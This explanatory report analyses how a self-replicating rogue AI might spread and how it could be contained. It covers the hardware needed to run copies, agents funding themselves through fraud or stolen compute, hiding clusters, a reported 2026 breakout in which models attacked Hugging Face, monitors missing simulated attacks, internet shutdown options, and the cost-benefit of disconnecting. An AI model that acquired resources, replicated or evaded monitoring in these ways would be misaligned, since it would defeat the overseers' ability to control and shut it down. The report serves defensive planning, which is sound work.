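| Model | Size of weights | Smallest practical machine |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each | 13.5 GB | One gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory |
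| Palisade's larger Qwen model, 122 billion parameters | 119 GB | Two H100s |
| Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion parameters at 4 bits each | 500 GB | One server with eight H100s |

Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, was the most capable open-weight model in May 2026, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of their best models, but those models probably don't need a whole data center to run either. Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run.

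One copy can also do the work of many agents, because AI chips process requests in batches. Epoch AI's theoretical calculation found that a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6 is most efficient when handling around 870 requests at once. A few hidden servers could therefore run many agents.

### Who owns the machines

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of these "H100-equivalents" were in operation. The unit measures speed rather than memory, so it gives only a rough idea of how many copies of a model the chips could hold.

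Nvidia's newer racks allow a more direct estimate. The company had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks, which together had roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Kimi K2.6 fits on three GB200 chips or two GB300 chips, so these racks alone could hold about 1.4 million copies.

Most of this hardware belongs to a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use from cloud companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

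This concentration makes a large model easier to contain. A cloud company can usually identify the customer renting a server and switch the server off remotely, so a government could reach most suitable machines through five companies.

If those five companies kept a replicating AI off all their machines, and it would otherwise have found machines in proportion to each owner's share of the world's computing power, each copy would produce 71% fewer new copies. By the threshold of 1 − 1/R, that stops growth only if each copy would otherwise have produced fewer than about 3.4 others before somebody shut it down. The remaining 29% of the world's computing power is around 5 million H100-equivalents, enough to run more than half a million copies of a model that needs eight per copy.

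### Small models and falling costs

These totals leave out gaming cards, which people use in homes and offices worldwide. No government could shut them all down without disabling a huge number of personal computers. The question is then whether a model small enough to run on one of these cards could be dangerous.

Guan and colleagues' worm already ran on a single GPU, though it had easy targets. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the best models of any size on several general benchmarks. If the same lag held for hacking, then by about the end of 2027 a gaming computer could run a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into the AI Security Institute's hardened network. That is uncertain, because a small model can do well on a test of knowledge and still fail at a task that takes 15 hours.

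Prices show the same trend. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. At 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $6 in two years.

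A lower price does not always mean that a model needs fewer computing resources, since prices can also fall when chips improve or providers serve more customers from each machine. A rogue agent would still benefit, because it could do more with the money or hardware it had. A plan that covers every machine able to run a dangerous model this year may miss many that could run an equally capable one two years later.

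### Could rogue agents gather hardware and hide it?

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found no decisive barrier to rogue agents acquiring hardware on a large scale. Agents might earn money, for example through online fraud, and use it to rent or buy chips. The three judged that agents running on many hidden clusters would be hard to shut down, but they disagreed about whether relatively weak agents would ever reach that scale.

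Air and colleagues at Palisade similarly argue that once agents have spread beyond the machines they started on, there is no single off switch. But they think an agent acting on its own initiative faces more obstacles than one people release deliberately.

Renting hardware would be expensive for a replicating AI. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose that year from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is very roughly $130,000 a year for a server with eight H100s, and a small customer would probably pay more. The AI would therefore have to earn the equivalent of a good professional salary to cover the cost of each server, although one server can run many agents at once.

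The agents would also need accounts, which defenders could try to deny them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests strict identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance job sites. These would make it harder for agents to earn and spend money. They would not stop an agent that had a human accomplice or a stolen account, and banks already struggle with criminals who have either.

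An AI that stole computing power wouldn't have to pay for it, but would be easier to notice. AI chips are in short supply, so few sit idle, and a customer whose server slows down is likely to complain. A cloud company that looked could also see the large transfers and unusual GPU activity that Air and colleagues list as warning signs.

But a dangerous population could be a very small share of the total. A thousand eight-chip servers would make up 0.05% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that smugglers had moved far more than that into China by then, between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, despite American export controls. The smugglers had people to buy, ship and install the chips, and a rogue AI would have to find people to do the same. Even so, the estimate shows that records of chip sales can miss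 hundreds of thousands of chips.

The "Rogue Replication Timeline", a version of the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, describes about 100,000 rogue AI instances by November 2026, most of them trying to make money. Nothing like this had become public by early December. That is some evidence for the view that weak agents would struggle to spread. It is little reassurance about stronger agents, because models improved greatly during 2026 and the most capable ones are not available to download.

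### How ready are plans for an emergency shutdown?

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of advanced AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, argues that governments should at least build an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide. It recommends this even to people who do not want a halt now.

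In July 2025 Barnett and colleagues graded the technology such plans would need. "High" means that no technical obstacle remains, "medium" that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" that not even a working prototype exists. These are some of the grades, which they call preliminary:

| Measure | Technological readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High |
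| Inspecting data centers | High |
| Controls at data centers, such as switches that disable chips | High |
| Moving AI chips into a small number of registered data centers | Medium |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Medium |
| Chips that report their own location securely | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting consumer hardware | Low |

Governments could therefore already use the most important measures against a large model, if they agreed to. The grades cover only the technology. Even the most mature inspection technique can be useless if a country refuses inspectors, and Barnett expects many states to be reluctant to open military data centers to rivals.

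The two measures graded "low" are the ones most needed against hidden clusters and small models. Barnett proposes requiring new AI chips to prove their location in order to work, so an owner who moved one to a secret site could no longer use it. But the roughly 20 million AI chips already sold by late 2025 lack this feature. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, chips sold before such a rule would make up about 15% of total capacity after two years, but millions of them would still be working.

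Barnett also recommends selling fewer AI chips directly to small buyers and instead giving those buyers access through cloud companies. That would keep hardware where authorities can find it. New chips are easier to track than old ones because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most complex machines TSMC uses.

Most of these proposals aim to prevent the training of a dangerous model, which takes a cluster too large to hide easily. Barnett considers containment much harder once the model exists. Developers train many copies of a model on different chips and save more copies along the way, and nobody yet has a reliable way to prove to others that every copy is gone. Barnett thinks it would be almost impossible to reverse the situation if an autonomous, dangerous model got out.

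In an emergency, responders would first have to find the machines running the AI, for instance by tracing internet addresses. Barnett and colleagues think it would be technically fairly simple to shut down an AI confined to data centers, but they are unsure that anyone could shut it down if it had spread widely among personal computers. They suggest research into last resorts such as cutting off parts of the electricity grid.

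Governments have done at least some rehearsing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants played senior US officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was behind the attack. Until officials know that, they may not know whether to call a cloud company or a foreign government.

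### Could anyone switch off the internet?

If an AI had spread too widely for anyone to find every copy, governments might try to cut the connections between the copies. Vermeer (2025) examined this option for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. The paper covers only an extreme case, in which the AI has spread or soon will spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe, and the United States has to act quickly and alone.

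One method would be to withdraw the routes that internet traffic follows. The internet consists of many separately run networks, and each announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. If a network withdraws these announcements, other networks can no longer send traffic to it. About a dozen very large "Tier 1" providers connect the rest. If all of them withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable.

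But most of the Tier 1 providers are probably outside the United States, and the American government would have to control nearly all of them at once. Monitoring systems would detect the change and might automatically reverse it. A capable AI could also set up new routes through smaller or private networks. Vermeer considers forging or revoking the cryptographic certificates that some networks use to check routes, but too few networks use them for this to work everywhere.

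Another method would be to disable the domain name system, which translates names, such as website names, into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer thinks this may be the more practical option. However, networks keep local copies of the records, so it would probably take about a day for most lookups to fail.

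Disabling the domain name system would disrupt people more than a replicating AI. The worms Code Red and Slammer attacked numerical addresses directly, so doing so would not have slowed them. An AI agent that uses ordinary websites would have more trouble, but it could save the numerical addresses it needs.

The most thorough method would be to disconnect cables. Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,000 internet exchange points, and undersea cables reportedly carry over 99% of traffic between continents. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt a large majority of traffic. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and satellites and large companies' private cables would still carry some traffic.

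Partial disconnection would hinder large models more than small ones. Kimi K2.6, at 500 gigabytes, takes a little over an hour to transfer at 1 gigabit per second. It would take more than four and a half days if only a 10-megabit-per-second link survived. Existing copies could still exchange short messages, so the AI might spread more slowly but keep most of its ability to coordinate.

None of these methods removes the AI from the machines it already occupies. Cutting connections between regions, like closing a border, doesn't slow spread within each region. Vermeer therefore concludes that an internet shutdown could at best contain a rogue AI, and that people would have to eradicate it some other way while unable to use the internet.

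Losing the internet could seriously handicap the people responding to the AI. In 2003 internet providers discussed online which ports to block against the Blaster worm, and computer owners downloaded Microsoft's fix. During a shutdown, responders would need telephones that don't depend on the internet, printed contact lists and software updates on disks. They might also be unable to monitor the AI's remaining traffic, which is one of the few ways to find it.

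Vermeer also considers sending out another AI to find and delete the rogue one, perhaps before cutting connections. The repair worm Welchia is a discouraging precedent, since it generated more traffic than Blaster, the worm it was written to remove. An AI given enough freedom to beat the rogue one might also escape control.

A more drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations. Buildings would shield many of the computers inside, and other nuclear powers might mistake the operation for an attack. If the authorities know which machines to target, Vermeer considers cutting power to a data center or region a better choice.

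### What national shutdowns let through

Nobody has shut down the whole internet, but governments have often disconnected their own countries, usually during protests or war. Shortly after midnight on 28 January 2011, during the uprising against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's main internet providers withdrew their routes one after another within about half an hour, making around nine in ten Egyptian networks unreachable.

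This was possible because a handful of companies, all dependent on government licences, carried nearly all the country's traffic. Noor, a small provider whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed connected for three more days. Some Egyptians used old modems to dial internet providers abroad. Service returned on 2 February.

During its war with Israel in June 2025, Iran left most of its internet routes in place and filtered the traffic instead, so the country still looked connected to anyone who checked only the routes. NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, measured connectivity at about 3% of its normal level. Some services inside Iran kept working because the government had spent years building a national network that could run without the global internet.

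Iran cut off nearly all outside traffic again on 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests, and began to restore it only later that month. Some officials and approved organisations kept their access. Other people used smuggled Starlink satellite terminals, whose signals the authorities tried to jam.

Schneier on Security's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025) lists other ways to get around shutdowns, including foreign SIM cards near borders and direct links between nearby devices. These have had varying success, but most people lose internet access.

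That is enough for a government that wants to stop protesters from organising, but it may not be enough to contain software that copies itself. If 3% of a replicating AI's attempts to cross the border still succeeded, and its copies doubled every 50 minutes, the shutdown would delay its spread across the border by just over four hours, according to the delay formula. Copies already inside the country could also have kept spreading over Iran's domestic network.

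An AI would first have to find a machine with a working link to the outside, and there may be few of those. Once it controlled one, it could relay messages for copies on other machines. A good satellite connection would also be fast enough to send a small model.

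## What does disconnection cost, and when is it worth it?

Disconnecting is worthwhile if the probability that the threat is real, multiplied by the loss that disconnecting would avert, exceeds the harm that disconnecting would do. Cutting off one company for a few days can be worthwhile even when the threat is unlikely. Shutting down a country's internet is worthwhile only when the threat is likely or the possible loss is enormous. The harm from disconnecting is hard to measure because it has to be separated from the damage done by the epidemic or cyberattack itself.

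### How much of the loss in 2020 came from lockdowns?

The world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020, after growing by nearly 3% the year before. Output was roughly $5 trillion lower than it would have been with another year of normal growth. Britain's output fell by about a tenth and America's by about 2%. These losses are from the whole pandemic, and the share caused by lockdowns depends on what people would have done without them.

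Goolsbee and Syverson found that legal orders explained only 7 percentage points of the 60-point fall in visits to American businesses, so most of the customers who stayed away would probably have done so without the orders. A simple comparison over time ignores people's own caution and would suggest that the orders cut visits by about half. When some states and counties lifted their orders, activity rose by only about 5%.

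Visits are an imperfect measure of economic activity, since people may shop less often but buy more each time. The study also leaves out factories. Goolsbee and Syverson cite research by Gupta and colleagues that attributes 60% of the fall in American employment to state policies, though some of that fall may have begun before the policies. Spending in Scandinavia fits the smaller estimate better. Andersen and colleagues found in 2020 that spending fell by about 25% in Sweden, which had no lockdown, and by 29% in Denmark, which did.

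Closing schools reduced children's learning, a loss that output figures for 2020 mostly leave out. Engzell and colleagues compared the test results of about 350,000 Dutch primary pupils before and after an eight-week closure. The pupils had lost about a fifth of a school year's learning, roughly what they would have lost if they had learned nothing at home. The loss was up to 60% larger among children whose parents had little education. A 2023 review of 42 studies from 15 countries put the average loss during the pandemic at about a third of a school year's learning.

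In 2021 the World Bank, UNESCO and UNICEF estimated that the pandemic's school closures could cost pupils $17 trillion in lifetime earnings, more than three times the loss of output in 2020. The forecast spans decades and assumes that pupils never catch up. Even so, a government that counts only this year's lost output will underestimate what closing schools costs.

### Did closures hurt business in 1918?

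*Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2022) compares American cities that acted quickly and kept many measures in force with more lenient ones. It measures disruption by turning a trade journal's weekly descriptions of business conditions, such as "good" or "poor", into an index for 27 cities. A score of 100 means no disruption, and 0 means disruption in all three of wholesale trade, retail trade and manufacturing.

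Between September 1918 and February 1919 the index fell by 41 points in the strict cities and 52 in the lenient ones. A statistical comparison that covers a longer period and allows for differences between the cities instead suggests that strict measures lowered the index by 5 points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 14.7 to a rise of 4.6. A fall of 14.7 points would be about a third of the slump. The data are therefore consistent with closures that did no economic harm, but also with closures that made the slump considerably worse, so the paper's title overstates the evidence.

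An early version of the paper, from 2020, also reported that strict cities had grown faster after the pandemic. Lilley, Lilley and Rinaldi, in *Public Health Interventions and Economic Growth*, replied that these cities were already growing faster before the pandemic. After adjusting for this, they found the effect of the measures was "a noisy zero", meaning it could have been substantially positive or negative.

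Correia, Luck and Verner (2020), in *Response to Lilley, Lilley, and Rinaldi (2020)*, pointed out that their critics had used 1917 population figures that the Census Bureau had projected from growth between 1900 and 1910. The figure for Seattle was higher than the city's actual population in 1930. But they accepted that their own evidence was "indicative, not conclusive". In the 2022 version of their paper, they take account of each city's population in 1900 and 1910, and conclude only that strict cities did no worse in the following years.

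Closures plausibly cost little in 1918, because sickness was already keeping workers at home and fear was keeping customers away. Correia and colleagues warn against applying the result to COVID-19, which killed far fewer people of working age and led to much broader closures.

### What network outages cost

Accidental outages give some idea of the harm that deliberately disconnecting a modern economy would do. On 8 July 2022 staff at Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, deleted a filter while upgrading its network, and the central routers crashed within minutes. According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), more than 12 million customers lost service, and restoring it took about 26 hours. Electronic payments and emergency calls to 9-1-1 failed.

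On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the losses of the largest American companies, except Microsoft. Six airlines lost about $860 million in total, while 130 manufacturers lost only $36 million. Disconnecting computers would probably cost less than crashing them, because staff could still use them offline and would not have to repair them.

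On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's cloud data centers in Northern Virginia disrupted services such as Venmo, Zoom and Snapchat. Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) reports that the most severe phase lasted about two and a half hours and a milder phase lasted another seven and a half. The most severe phase came at night in the United States, which limited the losses. But the disruption spread to other regions because Amazon services there also depended on Virginia.

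| Outage | Estimated loss | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rogers, 2022 | C$142 million | The Canadian economy |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $5.4 billion | Fortune 500 companies except Microsoft |
| Amazon, 2025 | $500 million to $650 million | Companies in the United States |

All three estimates are rough. Parametrix, which produced the last two, sells insurance against outages. Another company, CyberCube, estimated that insurers would pay between $38 million and $581 million for the Amazon outage, with the low end more likely, according to Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025). Insured losses are usually much smaller than total losses, partly because many policies pay nothing for the first 8 to 12 hours.

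### How the calculators work and why they can mislead

The Rogers estimate came from NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool*, an online calculator that multiplies the length of a shutdown by measures of a country's digital economy. The Logic reports that the tool put the cost of a full day without internet in Canada at about C$718 million, or roughly 9% of what the country produces in a day. BNN Bloomberg's *Rogers pledges five-day credits as Bay Street weighs outage impact* (2022) reports that a bank analyst reached C$142 million by multiplying the tool's figure for 19 hours, nearly C$570 million, by 25%, Rogers's share of the country's connections. For the full 26 hours, the same method gives about C$195 million.

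*Net Loss* (Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem, 2024) argues that calculators like this may overstate the cost because they do not separate the effect of a shutdown from that of other events at the time. The World Bank, for example, estimated that shutdowns in Myanmar cost nearly $2.8 billion between February and December 2021, but the country had just had a military coup. Using data from 92 countries, the paper estimates that each extra day of shutdown costs $86.58 per person.

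That figure is hard to believe as a general rule. The average person in India produced about $20 worth of goods and services a day in 2021, so by that estimate a one-day shutdown there would cost more than four days of output. Countries that shut down the internet also tend to have more protests and riots, which also damage the economy, and Tagat and colleagues accept that it is difficult to establish cause.

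The Internet Society (2025), a non-profit organisation for which all three work, runs a calculator that uses a related method but gives a far smaller result. In its worked example, a ten-day shutdown of the whole internet in India causes an estimated loss of about $83 million. That is 0.03% of what India produces in ten days, a share about 300 times smaller than in NetBlocks' estimate for Canada. Part of the gap arises because the calculator multiplies the loss by 35%, the share of India's shutdowns that year that were national or regional, which makes little sense for a shutdown already known to be national. Even without this step, the loss would be under 0.1% of output.

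These estimates are so far apart that a calculator can give an order of magnitude at best. Both calculators also put the cost of ten days at ten times the cost of one. A one-day cut may cost less than the calculated figure, because many people postpone their purchases to the next day. A long cut may cost more, as shops run out of stock and small companies out of cash. In 2024 Delta Air Lines took about five days to recover from the CrowdStrike failure, longer than its main rivals, because its crew-scheduling system could not catch up. Delta put its loss at $500 million, more than half of what Parametrix had estimated for all six airlines.

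The calculators leave out deaths. The estimate of C$142 million for the Rogers outage, for example, does not account for customers being unable to call 9-1-1. When NetBlocks launched its tool, a director of the Internet Society acknowledged that nobody could quantify the harm to people from switching off the internet.

### When is a cut worth its cost?

Let p be the probability that the threat is real, L the loss it would cause if nobody disconnected, a the share of that loss the cut would avert, and C the cost of the cut. Disconnecting pays if

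p × a × L > C, or p > C / (a × L)

Suppose a three-day cut costs $1 billion a day and, if the threat is real, averts half of a $100 billion loss. Spending $3 billion to avert $50 billion is worthwhile if the probability of a real threat is above 3/50, or 6%. Such cuts would still save money overall with about 15 false alarms for every real threat.

The threshold rises quickly if the cut costs more or averts less:

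| Change to the example | Cost of the cut | Loss averted if the threat is real | Pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 billion | $50 billion | 6% |
| Each day costs twice as much as the day before | $7 billion | $50 billion | 14% |
| Leakage reduces the share averted to 5% | $3 billion | $5 billion | 60% |
| Leakage reduces the share averted to 2% | $3 billion | $2 billion | Never |

Leakage has such a large effect because a leaky barrier only delays the spread, by four hours in the example of a national shutdown with 3% leakage. It averts only the share of the loss that defenders can prevent in that time.

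The probability p depends on how often the alarm is wrong. Suppose a real threat appears on one day in 1,000, and the alarm detects 90% of real threats but also goes off on 1% of ordinary days. Over 100,000 days there would be about 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so an alarm would be right about 8% of the time, and a three-day cut would be worth making. If the alarm went off on 2% of ordinary days, it would be right only about 4% of the time, and the cut would not be worth making.

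Counting deaths can change the answer. American government agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. Even at $10 million each, preventing 5,000 deaths would be worth the $50 billion in the example. But the cut could also kill people, for instance by blocking emergency calls, and those deaths count against it.

The rule is least useful for the worst threats. If a rogue AI could cause a loss of $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, a disconnection that cost $3 billion and averted half of that loss would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.006%. Nobody can tell whether the probability of such an event is 0.006% or a tenth of that, and a government that disconnected at every alarm above that level might never stay connected for long. It would do better to decide in advance what evidence should trigger a disconnection, such as a working copy of a dangerous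 model found on a stolen server.

### Applying the rule to a replicating AI

Suppose a replicating AI might cause a $100 billion loss. The table shows how likely that threat has to be for each of three kinds of disconnection to be worth its cost. The costs are rough extrapolations from past disruptions.

| Cut | Assumed cost | Pays above, if it averts half the loss | Pays above, if it averts a tenth |
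|---|---|---|---|
| One large company for a week | $150 million | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| One major cloud region for a day | $1.5 billion | 3% | 15% |
| The American internet for three days | $24 billion | 48% | Never |

The first cost is close to what Jaguar Land Rover lost per week without production. The second is the cost of the Amazon outage scaled up to 24 hours. It is probably too low, because a deliberate closure would shut the whole region during working hours. The third is based on the assumption that the United States would lose 9% of its daily output, the figure NetBlocks' tool uses for Canada.

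A narrow cut costs so much less than a broad one that it is worth trying even when it will probably fail. If there is a 10% chance that every copy is still inside one company, and disconnecting the company would then avert the whole loss, the cut averts a tenth of the loss on average. It is then worth its cost if the probability of the loss without it is at least 1.5%. Once copies have spread elsewhere, only broader options remain, which cost more and may avert less.

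The company may see the decision differently, because it pays for the cut while most of the benefit goes to others. If the AI would cost the company only $200 million, then even if a week offline prevented all of that loss, disconnecting would be worthwhile for the company only if the threat were at least 75% likely. A government could correct for this by compensating companies that disconnect or by requiring them to do so.

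Segmentation works even when nobody has noticed the threat, but the organisation pays for it even if no threat ever comes. For example, if a retailer faced a possible loss of £300 million, as M&S did, segmentation that cost £2 million a year and halved the loss would break even if the chance of such an attack were 1.3% a year. Segmentation also makes later disconnections cheaper, because staff can disconnect one zone and keep the rest running.

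After its outage, Rogers decided to separate its wireless and wireline networks so that a failure in one would not disable the other. It told Canada's Competition Tribunal that this would cost C$286 million. If an outage like that one costs C$142 million, as estimated, the separation would have to prevent the equivalent of two to pay for itself, not counting any lives saved by keeping emergency calls working.

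### Acting before anyone is sure

Defenders often have to act before they know whether an alarm is real. They can investigate first, which avoids unnecessary disconnections but lets a real threat keep spreading in the meantime, or they can disconnect at once and reconnect if the alarm turns out to be false.

Take the $100 billion example again, with an alarm that has a 5% chance of being real. Suppose an investigation takes an hour and always finds the right answer, and that waiting that hour halves the loss a cut can avert. These are the average gains:

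| Response | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Disconnect for three days without investigating | −$0.5 billion |
| Investigate for an hour, then disconnect if the threat is real | $1.1 billion |
| Disconnect at once, then reconnect after an hour if the alarm is false | $2.3 billion |

Disconnecting first does best because an hour's cut costs only about $42 million. If restarting everything took a full day, a false alarm would cost $1 billion and the gain would fall to $1.4 billion. Investigating first would then be better for an alarm with only a 1% chance of being real. Being able to reconnect quickly is therefore valuable because it lets defenders act on weaker evidence.

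OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind after its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that a likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to its safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

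The deadline is short enough for agents that need about 50 minutes to make each new copy, as in the Palisade experiment, but far too long for a worm like Slammer. Even for AI agents, the half-hour starts only after the alert is issued, which OpenAI aims to do within another 30 minutes. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that the company eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

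Pausing a single training run or test is much less disruptive than shutting down a cloud region, so OpenAI can tolerate many more false alarms. The wider precautions take more computing power and time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored activity uses. It also paused some training for two weeks, and restarted its largest planned run only on 28 August, according to a later OpenAI statement.

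None of this helps if monitoring doesn't detect the attack. Axios reports that OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face, but it is easier to design an alarm for an attack that has already happened than for a new one. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten runs, and only eight were caught every time.

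### Who should have the authority to disconnect?

Employees have a personal reason to wait, even when the rule favours disconnecting. Someone who disconnects a company because of a false alarm causes an obvious loss and may be blamed for it, while someone who waits too long can usually say that the evidence was unclear. Agreeing beforehand who may disconnect what, and on what evidence, makes it easier for employees to act and saves the time they would spend seeking approval.

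In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that AI developers write clear procedures for escalating an incident, practise them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it.

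In August 2026 American lawmakers were trying to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The danger is that a government could use such a law for other purposes. Tagat and colleagues cite a count of 62 internet shutdowns during protests in 16 countries in 2022. A law could reduce this risk by limiting emergency powers to particular data centers or networks, making every order expire within days and requiring a court to review any extension.

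The authority to disconnect one company or data center is more useful than the authority to shut down a country's internet, because officials are more likely to need it early, when a narrow cut can still work. It is also less dangerous, because a mistake affects fewer people. Cloud companies could agree in advance to suspend a suspicious customer's servers for an hour while they investigate, much as banks hold suspicious payments.

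### What the ability to run offline is worth

An organisation that has prepared to keep working offline loses less from a cut. If preparation halved the cost of the three-day cut in the example, the threshold would fall from 6% to 3%, and defenders could accept about 32 false alarms for every real threat instead of 15. The preparation would also help in ordinary outages.

Rogers was badly prepared for the outage. Its engineers repaired the network through a management system that ran on the same routers, so they could not reach the equipment remotely when the routers crashed. Staff also relied on Rogers's own phone and internet service to talk to one another, so the company had to send them SIM cards from its competitors. Xona Partners found that Rogers took about 14 hours to identify the cause. Rogers has since built a separate management network and given its emergency staff connections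 from other providers.

Co-op kept its shops open in 2025 partly by ordering food manually. A hospital can keep printed copies of essential patient information, and a shop can keep enough cash to trade when card payments fail. These arrangements cost money and are slower than the systems they replace, so most organisations would use them only for their most important work.

Old procedures also stop working when nobody uses them. Staff who know the paper forms leave, and new software starts to depend on an outside service without anyone noticing. An organisation can find these problems by disconnecting itself for a few hours at a quiet time, with staff ready to reconnect it.
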